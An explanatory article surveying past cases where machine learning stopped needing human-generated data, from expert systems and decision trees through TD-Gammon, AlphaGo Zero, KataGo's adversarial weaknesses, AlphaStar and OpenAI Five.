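# Past cases where machine learning escaped a supposed need for human-generated data

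## What it means to need human data

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples or practice, whereas older programs followed rules written by a programmer. For most of the field's history, the examples came from people. Doctors diagnosed cases, chess masters played games, and laboratories measured molecules. More recently, language models have been trained on much of what people have put on the internet. Researchers in one field after another have said that the supply of such data would limit what machines could do, and sometimes they were right.

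A chess program can learn by copying human players or from the results of its own games. In the first method, its builders gather a million positions from the games of strong players, pair each position with the move the player chose, and adjust the program until it predicts those moves well. In the second, they give the program only the rules, have it play, and adjust it after every game so that the winner's moves become more likely. The second method needs a great many games but no record of human play. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton, one of the founders of the trial-and-error approach, drew the same contrast. He said that language models learn from a situation and what a person did in it, whereas learning from experience means doing things and seeing what happens.

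A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them. Imitation learning trains a model to predict what a person did in the same situation. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error, making actions that earn more reward (a number that scores the result) more likely. If π(a|s) is the probability that the model gives to action a in situation s, imitation learning raises the average of log π(a*|s), where a* is the action that a person took. Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward of the actions that the model itself tries. Only the imitation learning formula includes a*, so only that formula requires a record of what people did.

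The learner still needs a source of reward, which in chess is the rules. More generally, the reward can come through a simulator, a program that computes the result of an action, such as the rules of a game or a physics engine that calculates how a robot's foot will slip. It can also come from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right without asking a person, such as a proof checker or software tests. In self-play, the learner's opponents or partners are copies of itself. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, learned this way without any records of human games.

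Synthetic data are training examples that a program or model generates. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. A loop that generates its own data often starts with some human material, called seed data. Pre-training is the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. This is imitation learning, and developers now commonly follow it with reinforcement learning.

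### Kinds of human-generated data

The phrase "human data" covers things that have little in common except that people produce them. A demonstration is a record of someone doing the task, such as a master's game or the path of a robot arm that a person steered. A label is an answer attached to a case, such as "downy mildew" for a leaf or "stop sign" for a photograph. Experimental measurements differ from the rest because their content comes from nature, while people contribute the instruments and labour. Problem statements are questions given without answers, such as a set of mathematics competition problems. Text is what people wrote for purposes other than training models. Judgements of quality are verdicts on finished work, as when a person reads two summaries and picks the better one.

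A system can stop needing one of these kinds of human data and still need another. A program that finds its own proofs doesn't need human proofs, but it may still need people to state the theorems. A model may learn without human examples of good writing but still need readers to judge which draft is better. The claim that a system learned without human data is therefore incomplete until someone adds which kind.

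### Three claims that travel together

A data bottleneck is a claimed limit on a system's ability, set by the supply of some kind of human-generated data. Anyone who asserts one may mean any of these:

1. The present method needs this data.
2. No method can do without it.
3. Progress will therefore slow.

Researchers can settle the claim that the present method needs human data by retraining the same system on half the data, a tenth of it, or none, and measuring performance. If performance doesn't drop, the claim is false. The claim usually passes this test, since few developers pay for data they could leave out.

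The claim that every method needs human data to reach a goal is much stronger and much easier to overturn, because a single system that reaches the goal without the data disproves it. Failed attempts to build such a system can never prove the claim, but they make it more credible, especially when someone can explain why they failed. A supposed counterexample should be checked for indirect use of human data, for instance through a scoring rule that engineers tuned until the system behaved like an expert. It should also be checked for a change of goal, since human data may be useless for beating people at a task but define success when the goal is to behave as people do.

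The claim that progress will slow is a forecast with its own premises: that demand will exceed supply, that people cannot produce more data at an affordable price, and that no substitute will arrive in time. The forecast failed if the supply ran short but abilities kept improving at about the old rate. Researchers can change methods, so the forecast can fail even where the present method did need the data. It can still come true where a substitute was possible, if nobody finds the substitute for twenty years. Bottleneck-based reassurance, the argument that AI progress will slow or stop because a needed input is scarce, depends on the forecast, but the evidence offered for it is often only about the present method.

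### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

This kind of worry predates today's large training sets. In the 1970s and 1980s, the leading commercial hope for artificial intelligence was the expert system, a program that reasoned from if-then rules taken from a specialist. Its chief advocate was Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, who described in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) how his group built PUFF, an expert system that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. One of its rules gave a diagnosis of emphysema a certainty of 0.9 if four conditions were met, including at least mild obstruction of the airways and a total lung capacity at least 110 percent of the predicted value.

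No medical textbook contained these rules. The physiologist at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco could not simply recite them either, because in Feigenbaum's experience experts know more than they realise. So the engineers went through 100 chosen cases with him, wrote down rules, ran the program on more cases, showed him its wrong diagnoses, and corrected the rules. This took under 50 hours of the expert's time and under 20 person-weeks of the engineers', and produced 55 rules. On 150 new cases, the program agreed with the expert roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly a match was defined.

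That was a success, but on a small problem. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, wrote that such interviews usually yielded a few rules per person per day, while a complex task might need hundreds or thousands, and concluded that interviewing could not keep up with the demand for expert systems. He credited Feigenbaum with the name "bottleneck". The claim was correct about the method of the day, but Feigenbaum did not claim that no other method was possible. In the same 1977 paper he gave the bottleneck as a reason for building META-DENDRAL, a program that worked out rules for how molecules break up in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies substances by their fragments. The program used measurements in place of an expert's testimony, searching through possible rules and keeping those that fitted spectra recorded from known molecules. Its rule sets rivalled those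 of the chemists who worked with the group, and for some families of molecules whose theory the chemists had not finished, it found rules good enough for a major chemistry journal.

Quinlan's own program, ID3, shows how learning from examples worked in general. It starts from cases whose class somebody or something has already settled, each with a list of attributes, and builds a tree of questions. His toy example has 14 Saturday mornings, 9 suitable for some activity and 5 unsuitable. The uncertainty in a group with p cases of one class and n of the other is

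I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n)),

which for 9 and 5 comes to 0.940 bits. The program works out how far each attribute would reduce that figure. Asking about the outlook (sunny, overcast or rain) saves 0.246 bits, humidity 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so outlook becomes the first question. All four overcast mornings turn out to be suitable and need no further questions; the program repeats the procedure on the sunny and the rainy ones. Quinlan reported correct trees for training sets of up to thirty thousand cases. At no point does an expert have to explain anything.

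In 1983, Michalski, Davis and colleagues at the University of Illinois compared two sets of rules for diagnosing 17 soybean diseases in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*. Plant pathologists had described one set, and a program had derived the other from a few hundred diagnosed examples. In a test on 340 cases, the experts' rules ranked the correct disease first 71.8 percent of the time, and the program's rules did so 97.6 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller when a correct diagnosis among the system's alternatives also counted, at 96.9 percent for the experts' rules and 100 percent for the program's. This was one experiment on one crop, and Ben-David and Mandel, who later looked for similar comparisons, knew of nobody who had repeated it with other learning programs, fields or experts.

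The pathologists were still needed. They had diagnosed every example, and the descriptions used 41 features that the research team had picked as relevant and easy for a grower to observe. But the experts no longer had to explain their diagnoses. For a hospital or a farm service, that saved a great deal of work, because routine work produces a supply of diagnoses without explanations. Quinlan noted that training cases could come from such existing records or from a set that an expert composed for the purpose. His original problem, though, was to determine whether the side with a knight, facing a rook in chess, is lost within a fixed number of moves. The rules of the game settle that, so a computer can supply the labels too.

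### "The Bitter Lesson" and an objection

A generation later, Sutton (2019) made the best-known general statement about human input in AI. *The Bitter Lesson* describes a recurring pattern in seventy years of research. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but the gains level off and the built-in knowledge holds back further progress. The breakthrough then comes from search and learning on a much larger scale, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of people who had tried to program chess understanding, and Go followed the same course two decades later. In a speech recognition contest of the 1970s, statistical methods did better than systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features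 replaced hand-designed ones.

In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Sutton criticized building human knowledge into AI systems, which differs from training them on data that people produce. In his examples, chess search needed hardly any human data, but speech recognition improved, by his account, through learning on huge training sets, which people had to record and transcribe. His lesson held fully for speech recognition, even though the need for human data grew.

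The roboticist Rodney Brooks took up this point within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, using the example of a road-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person makes that mistake, since stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, but the network had no built-in way to recover an object's true colour from camera pixels. More training images might fix this, but somebody must collect them and label them correctly, which Brooks considered just as much a way of building in knowledge as programming a stage to recover colour. He called this "sleight of hand" and made the same complaint about the design of networks and training procedures, where human ingenuity enters at a different point. He concluded that one should count everything a solution requires, including human work.

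This is hard to fault as accounting, but it is less relevant to bottlenecks, because only some human inputs have to grow as a system becomes more capable. Engineers can design a network once and copy it for free, but people have to provide new labels for each new thing the system should recognise. An input that doesn't have to grow with ability is seldom a bottleneck.

Sutton has since applied his argument to language models. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported that by July 2026 he had left John Carmack's company, Keen, to build a system that learns in real time. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the new company, Oak Lab, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they absorb vast computation but depend on a finite internet. He dismissed synthetic data as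 "a big mistake". His co-founder Javed explained that it still requires human experts to decide which data are good, build the simulator and fix it when it doesn't match the real world. This is Brooks's objection, now used to support Sutton's programme. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied that newer self-driving companies had trained largely in simulation, with good results, and Javed asked how many engineers that had taken. Both men have a commercial interest in rejecting synthetic data, since they are building their company on the opposite approach.

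Patel suggested to Sutton that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, because it gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those. Sutton rejected this as a route to general intelligence. He granted that one can always start with human knowledge and scale up afterwards, but said that in practice researchers become attached to that knowledge and lose to those who do without it. He allowed that mathematics is a special case, closer to computation than to learning about the physical world. Whether human data help or hinder may therefore depend on the field, and has to be judged from the cases.

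### Four questions and three outcomes

Comparison between cases requires the same questions each time:

1. Who asserted the need for human data, and how strongly?
2. What replaced the data?
3. What human input remained?
4. How does the matter stand now?

The strength of the claim matters because it is unfair to refute a researcher who said "our system needs this" as if they had said "no system will ever do without this". The question about remaining input is meant to catch Brooks's sleight of hand.

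The answers lead to one of three outcomes. In a full escape, the human data became unnecessary. In a partial escape, less of it, or a different kind, was enough. Where the need held, the data remained necessary for the stated goal. Each verdict applies to one kind of data and one goal, so a system can stop needing human demonstrations but still need human-written problem statements.

Expert systems are a fair test of the scheme. Feigenbaum and Quinlan claimed that interviewing experts had a limit, in order to promote another method. Worked examples and measurements replaced the rules experts had stated in interviews, but specialists still diagnosed the soybeans and people still chose the features. Statistical learning has long since replaced interviewing as the main way to get knowledge into a program, but it required far more labelled examples than any knowledge engineer had to supply. The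 escape was therefore partial, and the demand for labels became the next bottleneck.

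## Go and chess: self-play replaces records of expert games

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM wrote TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that improved by playing against itself. He could compare self-play directly with learning from people because he had already built Neurogammon, a neural network (a model made of layers of simple connected units) trained on a database of expert games. Neurogammon had won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad.

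Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described the new program's training. The network takes a position and puts out an estimate Y of how the game will end. It picks moves for both sides by choosing whichever leads to the best estimate. After each move t, a formula changes the network's adjustable numbers, its weights w:

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ,

where the sum runs over the moves so far, α is a small step size, and ∇Yₖ measures how each weight affects the estimate at move k. If the estimate rises after a move, the earlier estimates were probably too low, and the formula raises them all. A λ between 0 and 1 makes the correction largest for recent positions. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of Yₜ₊₁, which is how the rules of backgammon enter the training.

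Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, started with random weights, and its first games against itself lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 for games between people. After 200,000 games, a small network that received only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon, which had learned from expert games and used handcrafted features, quantities that experts care about, such as the strength of a blockade. When Tesauro gave the self-taught network those same features, it became stronger than every earlier program, so TD-Gammon at its best still used experts' concepts, though not their games. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point, and experts changed how they opened the game after seeing the program's analysis.

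Tesauro doubted that self-play would work as well in chess and Go. Dice force a backgammon program into varied positions, but in a game without chance, a program playing itself might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Researchers had already seen this in checkers and Go. He suggested adding artificial randomness. He also guessed that starting from the raw board would work less well in chess and Go, because a piece's value depends so much on the pieces around it.

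### Human games in AlphaGo

No prominent researcher seems to have said that a strong Go program would always need human games. Tesauro's doubts come closest, and they were guesses about systems like his own. Using human games was standard practice, for good reasons. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017), the *Nature* paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, reviews earlier attempts at self-play. NeuroGo and RLGO, two Go programs that learned this way, had reached only a weak amateur level. Self-play had done better in chess, checkers, Othello and Scrabble, but those programs all used handcrafted features, and some also relied on piece values that people had set or on existing programs as opponents.

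In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to enclose territory and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional. In March 2016, it defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. AlphaGo used a policy network, which gave each possible move a probability, and a value network, which estimated who would win. DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate expert moves from thousands of amateur and professional games (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*), then improved it by reinforcement learning.

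AlphaGo's value network learned from the program's own games. A collection of human games contains many positions but comparatively few results, so a network trained to predict those results tends to memorise them. For the version that played Lee, DeepMind repeatedly retrained the value network on fast games that AlphaGo played against itself. By 2016, AlphaGo's training began with human games but already relied on self-play for much of what followed.

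### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero starts with a single network whose weights θ are random. For a position s the network puts out a list of move probabilities p and a value v between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win) for the player to move. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play into the future until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, and asks the network to evaluate it.
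2. It converts the number of times the simulations tried each move into a new list of probabilities, π, and picks its move from that list.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for positions where the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the loser's.
4. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖², and the improved network plays the next games.

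The first term of the loss penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second, −πᵀ log p, is large when the network gives low probability to moves that the search favoured. The third keeps the weights small, so that the network doesn't fit chance patterns in its data.

At each position in a simulation, the search chooses the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far after that move, or 0 if the move is untried. U is an exploration bonus equal to a constant times p√N/(1 + n), where p is the probability the network assigns to the move, N is the number of simulations so far from that position, and n is the number that tried the move. The bonus favours moves with a high p that the search has rarely tried.

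Suppose that a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that looking ahead always gives a value of −0.4 after A, +0.5 after B and −0.2 after C. The exploration constant is 1. The first simulation tries A, the most probable move, and returns −0.4. A now scores −0.4 + 0.6 × 1/2 = −0.1, against 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, so the second simulation tries B and returns +0.5. The remaining simulations also try B, except the twelfth, which tries A again because A's bonus has grown. After 20 simulations the counts are 2, 18 and 0, and π is (0.1, 0.9, 0).

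If training used the network's own p as its target, the second term would already be at its minimum and nothing would change. With π as the target, that term starts at 1.13, and moving the probabilities to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) cuts it to 0.72. The network now gives B the highest probability before any search, and the next search from a similar position can start from these probabilities and look further ahead. The search improves on the network because it evaluates positions several moves later, when the consequences of a move are easier to see.

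This could still fail if the network's value estimates were wrong, since the search relies on them. The only outside correction is the game's result. If v was 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and training raises v. One game is weak evidence about one position, but the errors average out over millions of games.

DeepMind also added the artificial randomness that Tesauro had thought necessary. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program chooses moves at random in proportion to their simulation counts. The search also mixes noise into the move probabilities at the position where it starts.

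### What the matches show

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A second run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues gave the resulting player an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. In a direct match, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11.

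The famous 100–0 score is poor evidence about the value of human data because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. The team measured the network's effect separately by training four networks on the same self-play games. Switching to a residual network, a newer design from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. By the usual Elo formula, a lead of 1,200 points means winning about 999 games in 1,000, so the better network alone could account for a score close to 100–0.

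In a cleaner test, the team used the same network design as AlphaGo Zero but trained it to imitate players on KGS, an online Go server. This network predicted their moves correctly 60.4 percent of the time, better than any previous system, and at first it played better than AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training, though it remained worse at predicting expert moves. Imitation rewards a network for matching an expert's move even when the move is a mistake, and doesn't reward it for finding a better one.

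That settles whether self-play beats pure imitation, but not whether self-play works better from a random start or from a human one. Sutton's warning against building on human knowledge concerns the second question. Master comes closest to testing it, because it used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating people. Master also kept handcrafted features and an older method of evaluating positions by quick random play, so its 327-point deficit can't be attributed to the human games alone. It was still far stronger than any person, so human games did not prevent superhuman play, though AlphaGo Zero reached it without them.

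### Chess, shogi and what people still supplied

DeepMind next applied nearly the same program, now called AlphaZero, to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, according to the full account published in *Science* in 2018. It won about 91 percent of its shogi games against Elmo, a champion program. Training for chess took nine hours, though on thousands of specialised processors.

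Self-play had less human data to replace in chess than in Go. Stockfish at the time evaluated positions with formulas that programmers had written and refined through huge numbers of test games, not by imitating grandmasters. In chess, AlphaZero mainly replaced this handwritten knowledge. The chess result also showed that Go was not a lucky case, because one procedure, with few changes, worked in Go, chess and shogi, which demand rather different skills.

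People still supplied a good deal. Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had of Go:

- the complete rules, which let the search compute exactly what follows from any move;
- a scoring method that gives an unambiguous winner even when players stop early;
- an input format that matches the 19 × 19 grid;
- the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.

They also borrowed the network design from image recognition and tuned the search settings automatically on the program's own games, so neither came from records of human play.

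Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, thought the advertising was misleading. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that the programs were far from blank slates. Programmers wrote the tree search, none of which was learned, and human insight also shaped the network's design and the use of symmetry. He took the programs' success as support for his view that AI needs more innate structure.

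Marcus was right about what the programs contained, and "without human knowledge" is too strong a title. But some items on his list turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaZero made no use of board symmetries, which chess and shogi lack, and still played Go at a superhuman level. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searched with a learned model of the game and matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, though it still needed the real rules to produce its training games. Marcus, like Brooks, was counting design work, which engineers do once, but the supposed need here was for records of expert play, and self-play removed it completely in Go, chess and shogi.

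Human knowledge was still useful for saving computation. AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly slow to understand ladders, long chasing sequences that beginners learn in their first lessons. KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019, also learns by self-play, but its network receives a hand-designed input showing which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder. This and many other improvements, most of them unrelated to Go expertise, greatly reduced the computation its training needed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that KataGo overtook two earlier open programs after 513 GPU-days, or days of work by a single graphics processor.

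### The weaknesses of KataGo

The same paper contains the most serious evidence against self-play. Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves and could use KataGo's network to predict the replies.

The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then forbade such passes and trained again. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. Training the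 new adversary took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go, but people can copy its method. A skilled amateur who co-wrote the paper studied its games and then won more than 90 percent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make his position hopeless. Others have used the method against several other leading programs.

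KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from handwritten positions in which the attack was under way. They added more as online players found new variants, until such games made up a few tenths of a percent. This brought a little human-made data back into a program that had learned without expert games. The known attack stopped working, but retrained adversaries found new ones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One trained attacker and defender against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its picture of the board from small patches, with a transformer, the design behind today's language models.

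| Program under attack | Attack | Simulations per move by the program | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | ring | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | ring | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | new ring variant | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
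| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | small ring | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer program | ring | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

KataGo is already well above the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move, so a lack of ordinary strength does not explain these defeats. The defences made attacks harder and less reliable, but none removed the weakness. The networks seem to learn each variant of the ring almost separately, whereas a person who has seen the ring once can recognise its variants.

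Because the transformer program failed in the same way, Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself has little chance to discover its blind spots, because its opponent shares them. Tesauro had a similar fear in 1995. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to unbeatable play in games like Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but real training falls short of this. One proposed remedy is to train against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did with its StarCraft program AlphaStar.

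Human games probably would not have helped. Professionals had used KataGo as a sparring partner for years before anyone is known to have exploited the ring. Strong players have little reason to build such shapes against one another, so a database of their games would probably contain few useful examples. KataGo lacked experience with strange opponents, and most of the adversaries that provided it were programs. KataGo is superhuman against people who play good Go, but it can lose to otherwise poor play that exploits this weakness.

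Players were still discussing the problem in 2026. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026) reports that Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing like an idiot. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo had he known the trick. His claim about AlphaGo is hard to check, but Wang and colleagues mention that another team's adversary won 65 percent of its games against a replica of AlphaZero that ran 800 simulations per move.

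KataGo has continued to train through self-play. Volunteers' computers have contributed more than 95 million training games since November 2020, according to the project's website, and KataGo received strong new networks in March and April 2026. In July 2026 it played a three-game match against Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, who started each game with two extra stones. Shin lost the first game badly and won the other two. He won them with sound, cautious play, avoiding fights and protecting his lead, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The two stones were worth about 17 points, according to an estimate in 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Even with these advantages, most observers had thought one win would be a good result for him.

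## StarCraft, Dota 2 and Minecraft: human examples as a guide to exploration

AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game of Go has a winner, so even a game between two very weak players gives some evidence about which moves were better. Many video games give a beginner much less feedback. If a player has to gather, build and plan for ten minutes before it can succeed, pressing buttons at random will almost never work, and reinforcement learning has almost no successes to learn from. Researchers call this the exploration problem.

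Suppose a task requires 10 correct actions in a row, with 10 choices at each step. Random play completes it about once in 10¹⁰ (ten billion) attempts. If the task requires 100 correct actions, random play succeeds about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, which is too rare for any amount of computing to overcome. A player that has learned from people to pick the right action 90 percent of the time completes the 10-step task in 35 percent of attempts and the 100-step task about once in 38,000, which is practical in a fast simulator. Designers can also give a small reward for each correct step. The player then has to discover only one new action at a time, at about ten tries each, so the 100-step task takes roughly 1,000 tries if the player remembers what it has found. Real games are easier than this because many different sequences lead to success, but human examples and intermediate rewards help for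 the same reasons.

### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies to destroy each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced the game as a research problem, reported that standard reinforcement learning programs could not beat even the easiest built-in opponent.

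Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of human players. DeepMind said openly that it needed human data. Each step offers up to 10²⁶ possible actions, and DeepMind wrote in *AlphaStar* (2019) that a system had "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies "without some prior knowledge". Self-play does produce winners in StarCraft, so the main difficulty is finding ways to play better rather than getting a reward. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, gives the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it uses them badly and loses more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. It would have to happen upon thousands of precise steps before aircraft helped it win.

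Human games were never scarce here. About 20 million are public, according to *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), and AlphaStar learned from 971,000 of them, all by players in the top 22 percent. It used them in three ways:

1. **Starting point.** The network first learned to predict what people did. Reinforcement learning began from that network.
2. **Penalty.** Throughout reinforcement learning, the program lost reward when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation-trained network.
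3. **Sampled strategies.** In some games, the program received a strategy taken from a human replay, including the first 20 buildings and units that the player had made. It earned extra reward for staying close to it, measured partly by how many changes would turn its own building order into the human one.

AlphaStar's agents trained against opponents from a league. Plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as when a player switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, so the main agents also played frozen copies of earlier players. The chance of facing each copy was proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the main agent's chance of beating it and p is a positive constant. With p = 2, an agent that beats three old players 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time would meet them in 1, 28 and 71 percent of such games. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses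 in the main agents or in the whole league, and the system periodically reset them to the imitation-trained network. After 44 days the league contained almost 900 players.

Imitation alone produced a version of AlphaStar better than 84 percent of ranked players, and the final version was better than 99.8 percent. AlphaStar's training league gave it more varied opponents than KataGo had, but did not remove every weakness. Huang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that Grandmasters easily beat AlphaStar with unusual strategies such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack with gun towers.

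To measure what the human games contributed, Vinyals and colleagues trained versions that used them to different degrees.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the human starting point | 1,020 |
| Starting point and penalty | 1,400 |
| Starting point, penalty and sampled strategies | 1,540 |

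On this scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0, the built-in Very Easy opponent 418 and the built-in Elite opponent 603. By the usual Elo formula, the version without human data would win fewer than one game in five against Very Easy. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation-trained program raised its rating by only 84 points, whereas the penalty added another 380. Human games therefore seem to have mattered most as a continuing influence during training. Without that influence, the program drops strategies it can't yet play well and concentrates on the ones that are easiest to improve.

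The experiment was much smaller than the real training run, with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, no exploiters, and at most ten billion steps. An agent in the full league would have processed about 190 billion steps at the reported speed of 50,000 a second. The team had also chosen the network's components for how well they imitated people, which may have put the version without human data at a disadvantage. The rating of 149 shows that AlphaStar's training method fails without replays at this scale, but not that every method would.

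No published StarCraft agent seems to have reached professional level without human replays. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found in *TStarBot-X* that a faithful copy of AlphaStar's method explored too little when run with less computing power. They added handwritten rules and six extra starting networks, each trained on replays that featured particular units or strategies. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that started from about 105,000 replays and beat two professional champions 2–0 each. In an early test, a network trained on only 4,638 of those replays imitated people nearly as well. Huang and colleagues' program, ROA-Star, started from about 121,000 replays and held three professionals to 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10 over 20 games each. These programs each specialised in one race, so their replay totals aren't directly comparable with AlphaStar's, but researchers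 have clearly managed with far fewer.

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, took a different route. They gave language models that write software a description of StarCraft II, access to the game and an empty file, and let them experiment. The finished programs play without consulting the language model. Three programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the hardest built-in opponent, which cheats. They needed no replays, although the language model had learned from a great deal of human text, which probably includes advice about StarCraft. Beating that opponent is also much easier than beating professionals. TStarBot-X could beat it after five days of league training, but after 33 days still lost one game in five to a player from the league below Grandmaster.

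### Dota 2

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five heroes, each trying to destroy the other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, chose an action for each hero about 20,000 times per match, usually from among 8,000 to 80,000 possibilities. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public.

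OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself rather than by imitating human games. Its opponent was its latest version in 80 percent of training games and an older version in the rest. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists 21 events, including winning, that added or subtracted points, with values that the team set from its own knowledge of the game. Winning earned 5 points, destroying an enemy barracks 6, and each unit of gold 0.006. A hero lost 1 point for dying and 0.15 for every second spent in the wrong lane (lanes are the main paths across the map). Adding such intermediate rewards, called reward shaping, lets a program learn from a death at once instead of having to work out half an hour later which of 20,000 choices lost the match.

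Shaping can distort the goal, since a program might collect points and neglect to win. Heroes also earn far more late in a match, which could drown out what happens early on. The team therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 30 minutes a barracks was worth 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3 points, while victory was still worth 5. Another adjustment encouraged teamwork. If a hero earned ρ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

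r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄,

where τ is a number between 0 and 1 called team spirit. A low τ made it easier for each hero to learn basic skills early in training, but the final aim was τ = 1, where all five share equally.

OpenAI Five thus replaced examples of good play, of which AlphaStar's builders had nearly a million, with a list its team wrote of what good players try to achieve. Brooks would count this list as human knowledge, but the team wrote it once, at the start of the project, and made only minor changes while the program went from random play to beating the champions.

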